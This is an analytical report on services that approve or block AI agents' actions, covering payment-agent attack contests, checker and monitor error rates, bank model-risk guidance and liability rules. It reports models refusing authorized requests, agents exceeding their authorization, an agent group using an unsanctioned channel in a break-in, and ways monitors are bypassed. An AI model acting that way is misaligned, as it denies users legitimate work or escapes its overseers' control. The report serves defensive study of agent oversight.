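The earlier live results in *Before the Tool Call* should be read with the same caution. Contestants made 879 attempts at the hardest level, and nobody claimed its $5,000 prize. But that level allowed no payments at all, so contestants could win only by defeating the check itself, not by persuading the model. At the easiest level, which allowed payments to anyone, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded.

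Uchibeke, whose company makes the system, designed, ran and analysed both tests. The data behind the replay are public, so others can recalculate the main results. Both tests used a single money-transfer tool in a simulated bank, and neither involved deleting records, sending messages or running code. The rules covered recipients, amounts, daily totals and required codes.

### What the rules let through

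At the middle levels, the rules allowed 25,453 of the 25,640 transfers they checked, though every transfer followed a message from an attacker. Most of the payments went to the approved recipient at the fourth level, where the agent's instructions were to pay that recipient if the paperwork was in order. Uchibeke didn't try to judge whether these payments were legitimate. The approved list shows where the money went, but not whether the person asking was entitled to send it. No ordinary customers took part, so the test can't show how often the rules would block legitimate work.

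Rules work well for amounts, recipients and categories because the request contains the relevant fact and the operator can set the acceptable values in advance. An agent permitted to read files but not to export data can't export any, however convincing the conversation that led to the request, because the conversation isn't an input to the rule.

Rules stop working when the request omits the deciding fact, or when nobody can list the acceptable values. *Before the Tool Call* excludes two such cases from its protection: permitted actions with unintended effects, and attacks through the content of a message. For example, an email to a regular client could pass a rule about recipients but contain another client's price list.

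### The same request for a different reason

A clerk might ask an agent to send the payroll file to an outside accountant. A thief who has taken over the clerk's account could ask for the same thing in the same words. The approval service would have to give both requests the same answer, as with Zhu and Wang's identical purchases.

*SudoBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of requests, one authorized and one not. When the models had no information about authorization, they couldn't tell the two requests apart. They carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs, neither in 34.4%, and only the authorized one in 5.8%, which must have been luck. A more capable model wouldn't have done better, because the input didn't show which request was authorized.

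Giving models information about authorization helped, but not enough. When they were told where an instruction came from, their average score on one group of cases rose from 6.2% to 49.6%. In some of the remaining errors, models refused authorized requests because the data, such as personnel records, seemed sensitive. An approval service could get some of the missing information from a signed mandate, though mandates often leave out the reason for an action.

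### Within the limits and still wrong

An agent can also do the wrong thing while staying within its permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes actions that are individually permitted but unrelated to the delegated task or contrary to it. Making the model harder to fool doesn't rule out these actions, because the agent still has permission to take them.

In November, Visa (2026) published a benchmark in which 22 models from 12 labs attempted 15 shopping tasks, three times each. The customer in each task left some requirements unsaid. In one task, the customer wanted a TV and mentioned a brand that a relative had recommended, but the model had to ask about the budget, gaming features and the video format the family used. To pass a task, a model had to uncover every requirement and then either buy a suitable product or decline to buy if nothing fitted.

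The models passed 57.2% of runs. The best passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. They were also inconsistent, passing all three attempts at the same task only 34.2% of the time.

About 54% of the failed runs, or roughly 23% of all runs, still ended in a purchase. A model also failed if it bought without asking enough questions, so some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck. The benchmark doesn't yet include checkout or payment, so it didn't test any approval system. But a TV that couldn't play the family's videos could pass checks on price, shop and product category, just as the wrong-sized racket could under Mastercard's format.

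If an agent buys the wrong TV, the customer can usually return it. The same kind of mistake is more serious when an agent with permission to restart servers restarts the wrong one, or when an agent sends a correct invoice to the wrong client. The approving service can catch these errors only if somebody has recorded which server or client the operator meant.

### Harm spread over several steps

A reviewer may need to know about an agent's earlier steps to tell whether an action is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an operator that tells its agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the file contains the data the operator wanted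 to keep private.

Limits on totals can fail in a similar way. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) distinguishes two cases. Either a later step pushes the total over the limit after a correct check, or nobody checks the total. In the first case, a service might approve a $9,500 order under a $10,000 limit, and another agent might then add $900 for delivery, bringing the total to $10,400.

The paper also describes a less obvious failure, in which several agents pass a case along and each summarises what it received. Every summary can be accurate, but details disappear at each step, and the case that reaches the final check may barely resemble the original. An approval service that relied on an agent's summary of a long task would have this problem, so it would also need the original instruction.

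### Actions that never reach the service

None of these checks can work unless the service receives a request. The security principle of complete mediation, which Surapani and colleagues apply to agents, requires a check on every attempted access. Products often make exceptions for speed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that in the automatic approval mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, file operations that the product already allows inside the working folder skip the model that reviews other actions. Skipping review may be reasonable for drafts, but a working folder can also contain the only copy of an important file.

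Some agents may never contact the service. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that identity checks, policies and logs all depend on the agent taking part. They suggest looking for unregistered agents by comparing the company's code, its running programs and the credentials it has issued. A running program that holds a credential but appears nowhere in the code would deserve investigation. Their scanner for this is separate software and isn't yet part of their running system.

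Agents can also find routes that nobody intended them to have. METR's outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after finding an unsanctioned way to communicate. An agent that finds such a route won't send an action request before using it. Removing the agent's standing credentials and isolating its computer are more relevant protections in that case.

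### Adding the session history

A session history like the one Errico requires is the best-supported way to catch harm spread over several steps. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and compares the effect of the next action with the user's instructions. It caught 69 of 80 prepared violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without the history.

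The monitor raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless requests. When it could block actions, one test agent caused unauthorized effects in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. The monitor didn't use a language model, and a typical check took 24 milliseconds.

It was much less useful when records were incomplete, catching 51 of the 80 violations. It also blocked actions when it lacked the evidence to decide, so the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%. Any gap in the records of low-risk actions that skip the check could therefore lead the approving service to miss violations and block legitimate tasks.

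*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit in a calendar test. In 22 of 60 runs, one agent revealed more in total than the user had agreed to. Checking each action against the stated purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that added up what the agent had disclosed prevented all the failures and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second agent never disclosed too much, even without a guard, so the size of the benefit depends on the model.

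Decisions are somewhat harder to predict when the service takes the agent's earlier actions into account. Fixed rules still produce the same decision for the same history, but an operator now needs to know that history, as well as the request and the mandate, to predict it. For example, the agent might be allowed to email a file on Monday but not on Tuesday, because of something it added to the file in between. The service should cite the earlier action when it refuses, or the refusal will look arbitrary.

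People who review requests need the history too. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| User's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| Same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% |

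The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions, in a test where half of all requests were harmful. They might do worse in a real job where almost every request is harmless.

### Comparing runs and pooling data

Some violations don't appear in the history of any one session. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers 10 o'clock when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and 11 o'clock when the same slot is a confidential interview. Both times are free, so each offer is fine on its own, but the reason the user is busy has affected what the assistant tells other people.

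In simplified form, their rule for any two runs t and t′ is:

if P(t) = P(t′) and D(t) = D(t′), then O(t) = O(t′)

P is the purpose and other ordinary inputs, D is the information the assistant may use, and O is what the assistant discloses. If two cases have the same P and D, they must also have the same O.

A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any violation of this rule. A single run always matches itself, so it can't break the rule on its own, and flagging it would be a false alarm. To catch violations, a monitor has to compare runs or raise some false alarms.

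Nine language models behaved much as this predicts. Eight never blocked the scheduling violation in 30 trials when they judged one step at a time, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked it in 3. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged it every time, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials.

Comparisons can mislead, however. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered the same times in both conditions, but the researchers' first analysis appeared to show a hidden leak because software that counted a particular word had created a difference. Two runs can also differ because of a harmless tie-break.

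An approval service with many customers could extend this idea by comparing requests across operators. If agents at 40 companies asked to pay the same new bank account within an hour, each request might look normal to the company that made it, but together they would be suspicious. There seems to be no published test of this approach. The closest evidence is the work by Pandey and colleagues, which compares runs of one agent.

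Pooling data across companies would also make decisions harder to predict than using session history does. The service might refuse a company's payment because of what other companies' agents had done, and the company couldn't check those records without seeing those companies' confidential business. Pooled data seem better suited to prompting a closer review than to refusing an action.

### Asking a second model

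A second model can consider things that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether deleting a folder fits the task. Several coding agents already use one to approve actions. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested these checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The tasks included cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files.

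The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorized ones. There was no good statistical evidence that they could tell the two groups apart.

Most of these errors occurred because the rules were unstated. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one task, for example, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. Replacing the checkers with stronger models didn't reliably help. The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

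| Coding agent | Unauthorized actions approved, before and after | Authorized actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

Some errors remained even when the checker identified the limits correctly. In one round, Codex's checker classified 30 actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and still approved 16 of them. Its explanations mostly mentioned that the action was small or reversible, which in effect treated low risk as a substitute for permission.

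Model checks also give inconsistent answers. Before the researchers added the limits, Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 unauthorized actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. This inconsistency makes limits on retries more important.

*Parallax* (2026) reports that model checks also blocked legitimate actions, stopping 18 of 50 at its system's strictest setting. A small model trained to spot malicious text caused 14 of these errors because it misclassified ordinary actions such as writing a file or sending an email. A larger model caused the other four, which the paper attributes to variation between runs. The default setting sent those kinds of ordinary action to the larger model instead, and blocked none of the 50. The system's fixed rules blocked no legitimate actions at either setting.

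Models can disagree even about what has already happened. Uchibeke had two other models search the APort Vault transcripts for unpermitted transfers. One found 99.1% of those that the payment records confirmed, and the other found 64.4%.

A second model is therefore safest as an addition to fixed rules. If it can refuse an action or send it to a person for review, but can't overturn a refusal by the rules, its mistakes can't let through a payment that the rules block, such as one to an unapproved recipient. It can still delay legitimate work by mistakenly stopping harmless actions.

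Clear limits may help more when the agent sees them before proposing an action than when the service uses them to check it. When Yang and colleagues had the three agents repeat all 128 operations tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorized action in any of the 384 runs. But the limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real operators would leave things out, and the study didn't test partial or mistaken instructions. It also didn't include attackers who adapted to the checker.

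## How should the approving service's decision model be tested and governed?

Anyone who relies on an approval service needs to know how often its decision model approves harmful actions and refuses harmless ones. Card issuers' models make the same two kinds of error, and bank supervisors have long-standing advice on controlling such models. Much of that advice depends on a steady supply of confirmed mistakes to learn from, but harmful agent actions may be too rare to provide one.

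### How a fraud score becomes a decision

A card fraud model scores how likely each payment is to be fraudulent, using details such as the amount, the shop and the card's recent history. According to Lobo, Visa analyses 500 data elements in every transaction. The issuer refuses payments that score above a threshold it sets. If scores run from 0 to 99, lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 stops more fraud but also turns away more genuine customers. The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake, as in the break-even rule for outages.

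The model needs labels to improve. These are records of whether past payments turned out to be fraud. Most come from cardholders who dispute a charge, often weeks after the purchase, so the latest fraud figures are too low. If only 60% of disputes arrive within a month, an issuer that has so far found 6 frauds per 10,000 payments from last month should expect to find about 10 eventually. Some labels are also wrong, because people sometimes dispute purchases they did make.

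An issuer can't tell from its records whether a payment it refused was fraudulent or genuine, because nobody disputes a charge that didn't go through. One remedy is to approve a small random share of the payments that the model would refuse. Suppose an issuer does this with 100 out of 10,000 such payments, and 30 prove to be fraud. It can then estimate that about 3,000 of the 10,000 were fraudulent and 7,000 were genuine. At $50 a payment, the 30 frauds it approved would cost $1,500.

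Labels are harder to get for an approval service than for a card issuer. Approving a random 1% of suspicious database deletions to see what happens would be reckless. The service would also hear fewer complaints about its bad approvals, because a cardholder gets a statement and has a reason to read it, while a client whose details an agent emailed to a stranger may never find out.

### What a false decline costs

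The cost of a false decline, where an issuer refuses a genuine payment, depends heavily on what happens to the sale. Suppose customers attempt $1 million of genuine payments, the issuer wrongly refuses 1% of them, or $10,000, and fraud costs $1,000. The refused sales are worth ten times the fraud losses. But if customers pay half of that $10,000 another way, shops lose only $5,000 of sales, which at a 20% profit margin is $1,000 of profit, the same as the fraud losses. Estimates of the cost of false declines relative to fraud therefore mean little unless it is clear whether they count refused sales, lost sales or lost profit. Lobo gives no false-decline rate for Visa.

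Issuers also have a reason to refuse too many payments. With the invented interchange fee of $1.50 on a $100 purchase, an issuer that would bear the whole fraud loss does best to refuse any payment with more than about a 1.5% chance of being fraudulent. If it also counted the shop's $20 profit, it would refuse only payments with more than about an 18% chance. An approval service that was liable for bad approvals but not for needless refusals would have the same bias, so customers would need to see both error rates.

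### Ten million actions, 100 of them harmful

Suppose agents request 10 million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a model catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would raise about 10,100 alarms, of which 99 would be real. The second column shows the same model's results when harmful actions are 100 times more common.

| | 100 harmful actions | 10,000 harmful actions |
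|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 99 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are real | **About 1%** | **About 50%** |
| Harmful actions missed | 1 | 100 |

The model is equally accurate in both columns. The share of alarms that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of actions that are harmful, s is the share of harmful actions the model catches, and f is the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags. When π is tiny, f dominates. For half the alarms to be real in the first column, f would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

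Published checkers are nowhere near that. Hossain and colleagues' history-based monitor flagged 5 of 120 harmless requests. At that rate, 10 million harmless actions would produce over 400,000 false alarms.

Having people review all 10,100 alarms is feasible, since it would take about 505 hours at three minutes each. But reviewers who did as well as Hossain's volunteers did with the best display would still approve about 24 of the 99 harmful actions and refuse about 1,400 harmless ones. They would probably do worse, because only 1 in every 100 alarms would be real.

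A service can increase the share of alarms that are real by using the model only where harm is concentrated. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful actions are among the 100,000 requests that change payees, permissions or backups. The model would raise about 180 alarms on those requests, 79 of them real. Only fixed rules would then be left to stop the other 20 harmful actions.

### Should every agent face the same threshold?

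An agent's underlying AI model may affect how often the agent makes harmful requests. If agents running one model make them 100 times as often as agents running another, the service shouldn't assume the same base rate (the share of requests that are harmful) for both.

The effect of the base rate on the threshold follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

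The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears with harmful actions than with harmless ones. Suppose a request has features that are 100 times more common in harmful actions. If 1 in 100,000 of the agent's requests is harmful, the chance that this one is harmful rises to about 1 in 1,000. For a second agent, with 1 harmful request in 1,000, it rises to about 1 in 11. A service could reasonably approve the request from the first agent and hold the same request from the second.

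Card networks are taking a small step this way. Lobo writes that Visa gives purchases by agents their own identifier so that banks can apply different risk rules to them. An approval service would need proof of which model was running, because operators would gain by falsely naming a well-behaved one. It would also have to start a new record when the operator switched models, and the new model should face a strict threshold at first because it has no history.

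### What bank supervisors wanted from a model

The classic advice on governing such models is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US. The guidance covers any method that turns data into quantitative estimates, including fraud scores. The right-hand column shows one way to apply it to agents.

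| Practice | Advice to banks in 2011 | Counterpart at an approval service |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List every model, with its purpose, inputs, limits and the people responsible | Include rule sets and language models, and the kinds of action each one decides |
| Independent validation | Have people with no stake in the model test it before use | Use testers who neither built the model nor sell approvals |
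| Outcome testing | Compare forecasts with what later happened, in a period not used to build the model | Compare decisions with later incidents and reversals |
| Drift monitoring | Keep checking the model as products, clients and conditions change, with a review at least once a year | Retest when a widely used agent gets a new model or tool |
| Change control | Let only approved people alter the code, and log every change | Number each version and put the number in every decision record |
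| Overrides | Record why staff overrule the model, and track the results | Record who let a flagged action through, and what it did |

The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted validators to be independent, but also to have the technical skill to find faults and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. A validator would not meet that standard if the sales team could ignore its findings.

The guidance recommends testing an old and a revised model against the same outcomes before replacing the old one. An approval service could have the new version score live requests without acting on its scores. If the two versions disagreed on 0.02% of 10 million actions, people would have a manageable 2,000 cases to read. But they would learn little from these cases about harmful actions that both versions approve.

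An approval service's model can have a high override rate even when it works as designed. In the example with 100 harmful actions, a perfect reviewer would overrule 99% of the alarms. Under the 2011 guidance, a high override rate is often a sign that a model needs revision, but that sign would mislead an approval service. The service should instead compare its override rate with the rate it expects, and investigate when the gap changes.

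Measures of drift can hide trouble as well. Credit analysts often use the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each score band now with the share at an earlier date:

PSI = Σ (new − old) × ln(new / old)

An approval service should watch its highest scores separately, because the population stability index can stay low even when their share rises sharply. Suppose the shares of low, medium and high scores move from 90%, 9% and 1% to 80%, 17% and 3%. The share of high scores has tripled, but the index is about 0.08, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable.

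Change control seems the easiest of these practices to carry over. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable format for the rules that govern an agent. Each card has a version number, so an auditor can see exactly what changed. Every exception needs a named approver, a justification and an expiry date. The cards accompany the agent and guide it, but an approving service could keep its own policy in the same format.

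### What replaced the 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter of 17 April, replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also adopted. The new text is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still covers model inventories, validation, outcome analysis and monitoring, but it doesn't mention overrides or control over changes to code. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the new one drops the yearly review and reduces the long discussion of validators' independence to a brief mention.

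Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

The guidance also leaves out most of what an approval service would use. Its definition of a model excludes fixed rules that don't rest on statistical, economic or financial theory, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank ran fixed rules, a statistical risk score and a language model as successive checks on an agent, only the risk score would clearly be covered. The Federal Reserve expects banks to rely on their general risk management for the rest. An opinion piece in American Banker (2026) criticizes this for leaving bankers to resolve the concerns about agentic AI themselves.

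The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, says the agencies will issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The request was still being planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

The OCC acted first, on its own, publishing a framework for its examiners on 4 November that does cover agents (OCC, 2026). The document calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. It suggests that controls could be tighter when an agent's failure would have worse consequences, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may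 cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance.

That is closer to what an approval service needs, but the framework sets no requirements, even for banks. It would apply to an independent service only indirectly, when an examiner reviewed how a bank managed the service as a supplier.

### The EU's fraud-rate test

EU law takes a different approach to online payments and judges the provider largely by results. Normally a payer must pass strong customer authentication, which means proving their identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a fingerprint. A payment provider can skip this for a payment it considers low-risk, but only if its own fraud rate is at or below a reference rate. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the rates:

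| Largest payment that can skip authentication | Highest fraud rate, card payments | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider can skip authentication on card payments of up to €500 only if fraud makes up at most €1 in every €10,000. For payments of up to €100, the limit is €13. The provider must also screen each payment in real time and find no warning signs, such as abnormal spending.

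*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the regulation, defines a provider's fraud rate as the value of its fraudulent remote payments of a given type divided by the value of all its remote payments of that type. Fraud counts even if the provider gets the money back, and the total includes authenticated payments as well as exempted ones. The European Banking Authority (EBA) specifies a rolling period of 90 days. Another EBA answer confirms that a provider has to meet the limit only with its own fraud rate, whatever the rates of the other firms in the payment.

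Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), a provider must stop using the exemption for payments of a given size once its fraud rate for them has exceeded the limit for two quarters in a row.

These rates may change. On 29 October 2026, the EU's Council of member governments adopted its first-reading position on the new Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The text still had to go back to Parliament, whose tracker listed the Council's position as "awaited" on 2 November. The regulation's measures will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Ue*). The detailed standards on authentication and fraud statistics are due 12 months after it enters into force (Sartor and Orban, 2026, *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*). The 2017 rates remain the ones to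 use until then.

A similar rule for agents would be attractive. An approval service could let an operator skip human review for larger actions as long as the operator's record stayed good, and a regulator wouldn't need to understand the decision model. Counting harm that was later undone would also stop a service from using backups to hide bad approvals.

But the test is reliable only when there are many small losses. A provider with €1 million in remote card payments over 90 days can have only €100 of fraud under the strictest limit, so one stolen payment of €300 would put it over. When losses are rare but catastrophic, a dangerous service would usually pass. A service that allowed one catastrophic action every ten years on average would have a clean record in about 39 of every 40 quarters, and a service twice as dangerous would have one in about 38. A regulator could learn little from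 the rate until after a catastrophe.

### Published error rates and seeded tests

An approval service should publish the share of harmful actions it approves and the share of harmless ones it refuses, separately for each kind of action, because an overall figure would mostly reflect calendar entries and small payments. It should also publish the number of cases behind each figure, since a record of approving no harmful deletions means little if only four were attempted.

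Seeded test actions can supply cases that real traffic doesn't. A tester sends the live service harmful requests that look real but lead somewhere safe, such as a bank account the tester controls or a decoy database. These requests would test the real service, including its current rules and any reviewer fatigue, whereas participants in the APort contest attacked a simulated bank.

If the service catches all n seeded actions, its true miss rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. Catching all 300 out of 300 therefore puts the miss rate for actions like these below about 1%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a miss. Seeding should also help reviewers stay alert, because adding 1,000 harmful tests to the 10 million actions would raise the share of alarms that deserve a refusal from 1% to about 10%.

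Tests of the decision model cover only the attacks their designers thought of. A service that learned to recognise the tester's accounts could also score perfectly while missing real attacks, so an outside party should write the tests and change them often.

### Reviewing what the service allowed

A later review of approved actions could find kinds of harm that nobody thought to seed. A random sample works well for common errors. If 1% of the agent's payments go to the wrong supplier, a sample of 1,000 payments should contain about ten of these errors.

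Random samples of approved actions are nearly useless for testing whether a model catches rare harm, because they will probably contain no harmful actions whether the model is excellent or very bad. If 100 of the 10 million actions are harmful, a model that catches 99% of them lets one through, and a random review of 10,000 approved actions has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it. A model that catches only half lets 50 through, and the same review still has about a 95% chance of finding none.

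A service can do better by reviewing more of the actions most likely to be harmful, such as those just below the threshold and those involving new payees. It then weights each case to estimate the total number of harmful actions. If it reviews one in five of the risky actions, each harmful one it finds counts as five. Reviewing only risky actions would miss harmful ones that the model scores as completely safe, so the service also needs to review a random sample of the rest.

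Another way to estimate how many harmful actions were missed is to use two checkers built in different ways. Suppose one finds 80 harmful actions, the other finds 60, and 48 appear on both lists. If the checkers work independently, the total is about 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. Together they found 92, so about eight were missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. But two language models may well overlook the same actions, which would make the estimate too low.

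### Reasons and appeals

Each refusal should include a reason the operator can act on. "Payment over the $5,000 limit" lets the operator correct the request or change the mandate, while "high risk" doesn't. But a detailed reason also helps an attacker who controls the agent adjust the next attempt. The service could give the agent a general code and send the full explanation to the operator's staff through a separate channel.

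When staff disagree with a decision, they need someone at the service who neither built the model nor made the first decision to review the case. An appeal over a server repair has to be quick, while one over a marketing email can wait a day. If the two sides still disagree, an outside body could decide. EU payments law is moving in this direction for consumers. The European Parliament's negotiators insisted that all payment providers take part in alternative dispute resolution if the consumer chooses it, according to *Payment services deal*, Parliament's account of the agreement behind the new regulation.

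Appeals also give the service some of the labels it lacks for refused actions, but they reveal only wrongful refusals. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. An operator will complain about a payment wrongly refused but has little reason to report a risky one that went through. If the service adjusted its model only in response to appeals, the model would gradually become more permissive.

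### When there are too few outcomes to validate the model

Outcome rates, random samples and appeals can all improve decisions about supplier payments, but they cannot validate a model that decides whether an agent may erase backups or change the controls of a power station. There may never be a confirmed case of the harm the service is meant to prevent, and one case would be too few to validate the model.

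Near misses help somewhat. The 99 harmful requests that the model stopped contain more information than the one it missed, because reviewers can study how each came about and which check caught it. Several services could also pool their incidents, as long as they used the same definition of harm. If 20 services each had one disaster every ten years, together they would have two a year, which is enough to learn from but too few to compare one service with another.

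Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that had too little data to validate a model before use was supposed to tell senior management and make up for the uncertainty with other controls. For an approval service, those controls should work even when the model is wrong. The service could cap how many records an agent may erase in a day, require two people to approve the erasure of backups, and hold every large deletion for a week. A low risk score shouldn't shorten that hold until there is evidence that the scores reflect the actual risk of deletions.

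## Who pays when an approved action causes harm?

Any approval service will let some harmful actions through, and somebody has to bear the loss. For card payments, law and network rules mostly determine who. Much depends on whether the customer authorized the payment, which is hard to determine when an agent misuses permission the customer gave it.

### What a cardholder can lose

US law limits how much a credit card holder can lose to a thief. Under Regulation Z, as explained in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1026.12*, the cardholder generally owes at most $50, or the amount the thief obtained before the issuer was notified, if that is less. If the thief used only the card number, online or by phone, the cardholder owes nothing. The limit also covers business cards, but an issuer can agree on higher liability with a company that gives its cards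 to ten or more employees.

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. It limits a consumer's liability based on how quickly they report a lost or stolen card. The limit is $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the loss, and $500 if they take longer. If they still haven't reported the theft 60 days after the bank sends a statement that shows it, there is no limit on what they can lose to later withdrawals.

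In *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, Benton (2025) gives an example in which a thief steals a debit card on Monday and its owner finds out the same day. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the owner calls the bank on Friday. The bank can make the owner pay $500. If the owner had called on Wednesday, the bank could have charged at most $50.

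Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if the owner wrote the PIN on the card, and a bank can't raise them by contract. Card networks typically go further and promise consumers zero liability for unauthorized purchases, with some exceptions. Consumers therefore have a reason to report theft quickly, but banks and merchants have most of the financial incentive to prevent it.

### How the loss reaches the merchant

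The issuer usually refunds the cardholder first. According to *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the issuer can then use a chargeback to pass the loss to the acquirer, and ultimately to the merchant, unless the merchant can show that the cardholder authorized the purchase. A shop that loses a dispute over a $200 jacket may lose both the jacket and the $200.

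Visa's monitoring programme also charges acquirers whose merchants generate too many fraud reports and disputes relative to settled transactions. According to PayPal's *Fall 2025 RELEASE GUIDE* (2025), an acquirer pays $4 per report or dispute if the combined total is 0.5% to 0.7% of transactions, and $8 if it is 0.7% or more. An acquirer with 1 million transactions and 7,000 fraud reports and disputes would owe up to $56,000, on top of any disputed payments it had to cover.

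These charges give the acquirer a reason to watch its merchants and drop the worst ones. Outside payment networks, nobody would pay a similar charge for connecting a badly secured database to an approval service.

### Paying for fraud until you upgrade

Card networks have also shifted losses to make companies adopt better security. In October 2015, the main US networks changed who paid when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. Until then, the issuer had generally paid. Afterwards, the shop's side paid if the customer's card had a chip but the shop could only swipe it.

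Visa counted about 400,000 US merchant locations that accepted chip cards just before the change, and more than 3 million within four years. It also reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip readers was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. That drop mostly reflects how hard chips are to copy. The growth in chip readers is better evidence that the threat of losses led merchants to upgrade, but some would have upgraded anyway, and the figures don't show how many.

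The card networks have a similar arrangement for online purchases that use 3-D Secure, a check in which the issuer confirms the cardholder's identity. A merchant that uses it successfully can generally pass the cost of fraud to the issuer. This gives the merchant a reason to add a step that might annoy customers, and the issuer a reason to do the check well.

Agents fit badly into 3-D Secure. The issuer looks at up to 150 pieces of data about the device and the customer's behaviour, and asks for further proof if something seems wrong. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by FBT Gibbons, another US law firm, explains that an agent running in a data centre looks suspicious because it has no typing rhythm or screen activity. The purchase then fails because the agent can't supply the fingerprint or text-message code that the issuer asks for.

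Suresh, who runs agent payments at the processor Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that no liability shift yet exists for purchases by agents, and wants new rules to protect merchants. Existing rules generally leave the issuer to pay for outright fraud if a registered agent pays with a correctly issued token. Since April 2026, Visa's public rules have expressly set requirements for agent transactions, including identity checks and use of the token. FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public rules.

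### When the agent had permission to pay

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy a replacement water filter, and it buys the wrong one at twice the price. Nobody stole the card, and the agent used genuine credentials, but the shopper hadn't given it permission to buy that filter.

The closest existing rule covers people who lend out their cards. In its comments on Regulation E, the CFPB (2016) makes consumers fully liable if they give a card or code to someone, such as a relative or co-worker, who then does more than the consumer allowed. They remain liable until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. Regulation Z has a similar rule for credit cards. If these rules apply to agents, the $50 and $500 liability limits don't protect the consumer.

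Existing US payment rules do apply to AI agents, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a June 2026 legal analysis by the law firm Goodwin. Goodwin considers liability between customers and banks largely settled. On this reading, customers who share their card or login details with a person or an AI bear the consequences, unless they had already told the bank that permission had ended or the bank broke its own security procedures. Credit cards give customers somewhat more protection, because Regulation Z allows disputes over goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. The merchant usually bears those losses.

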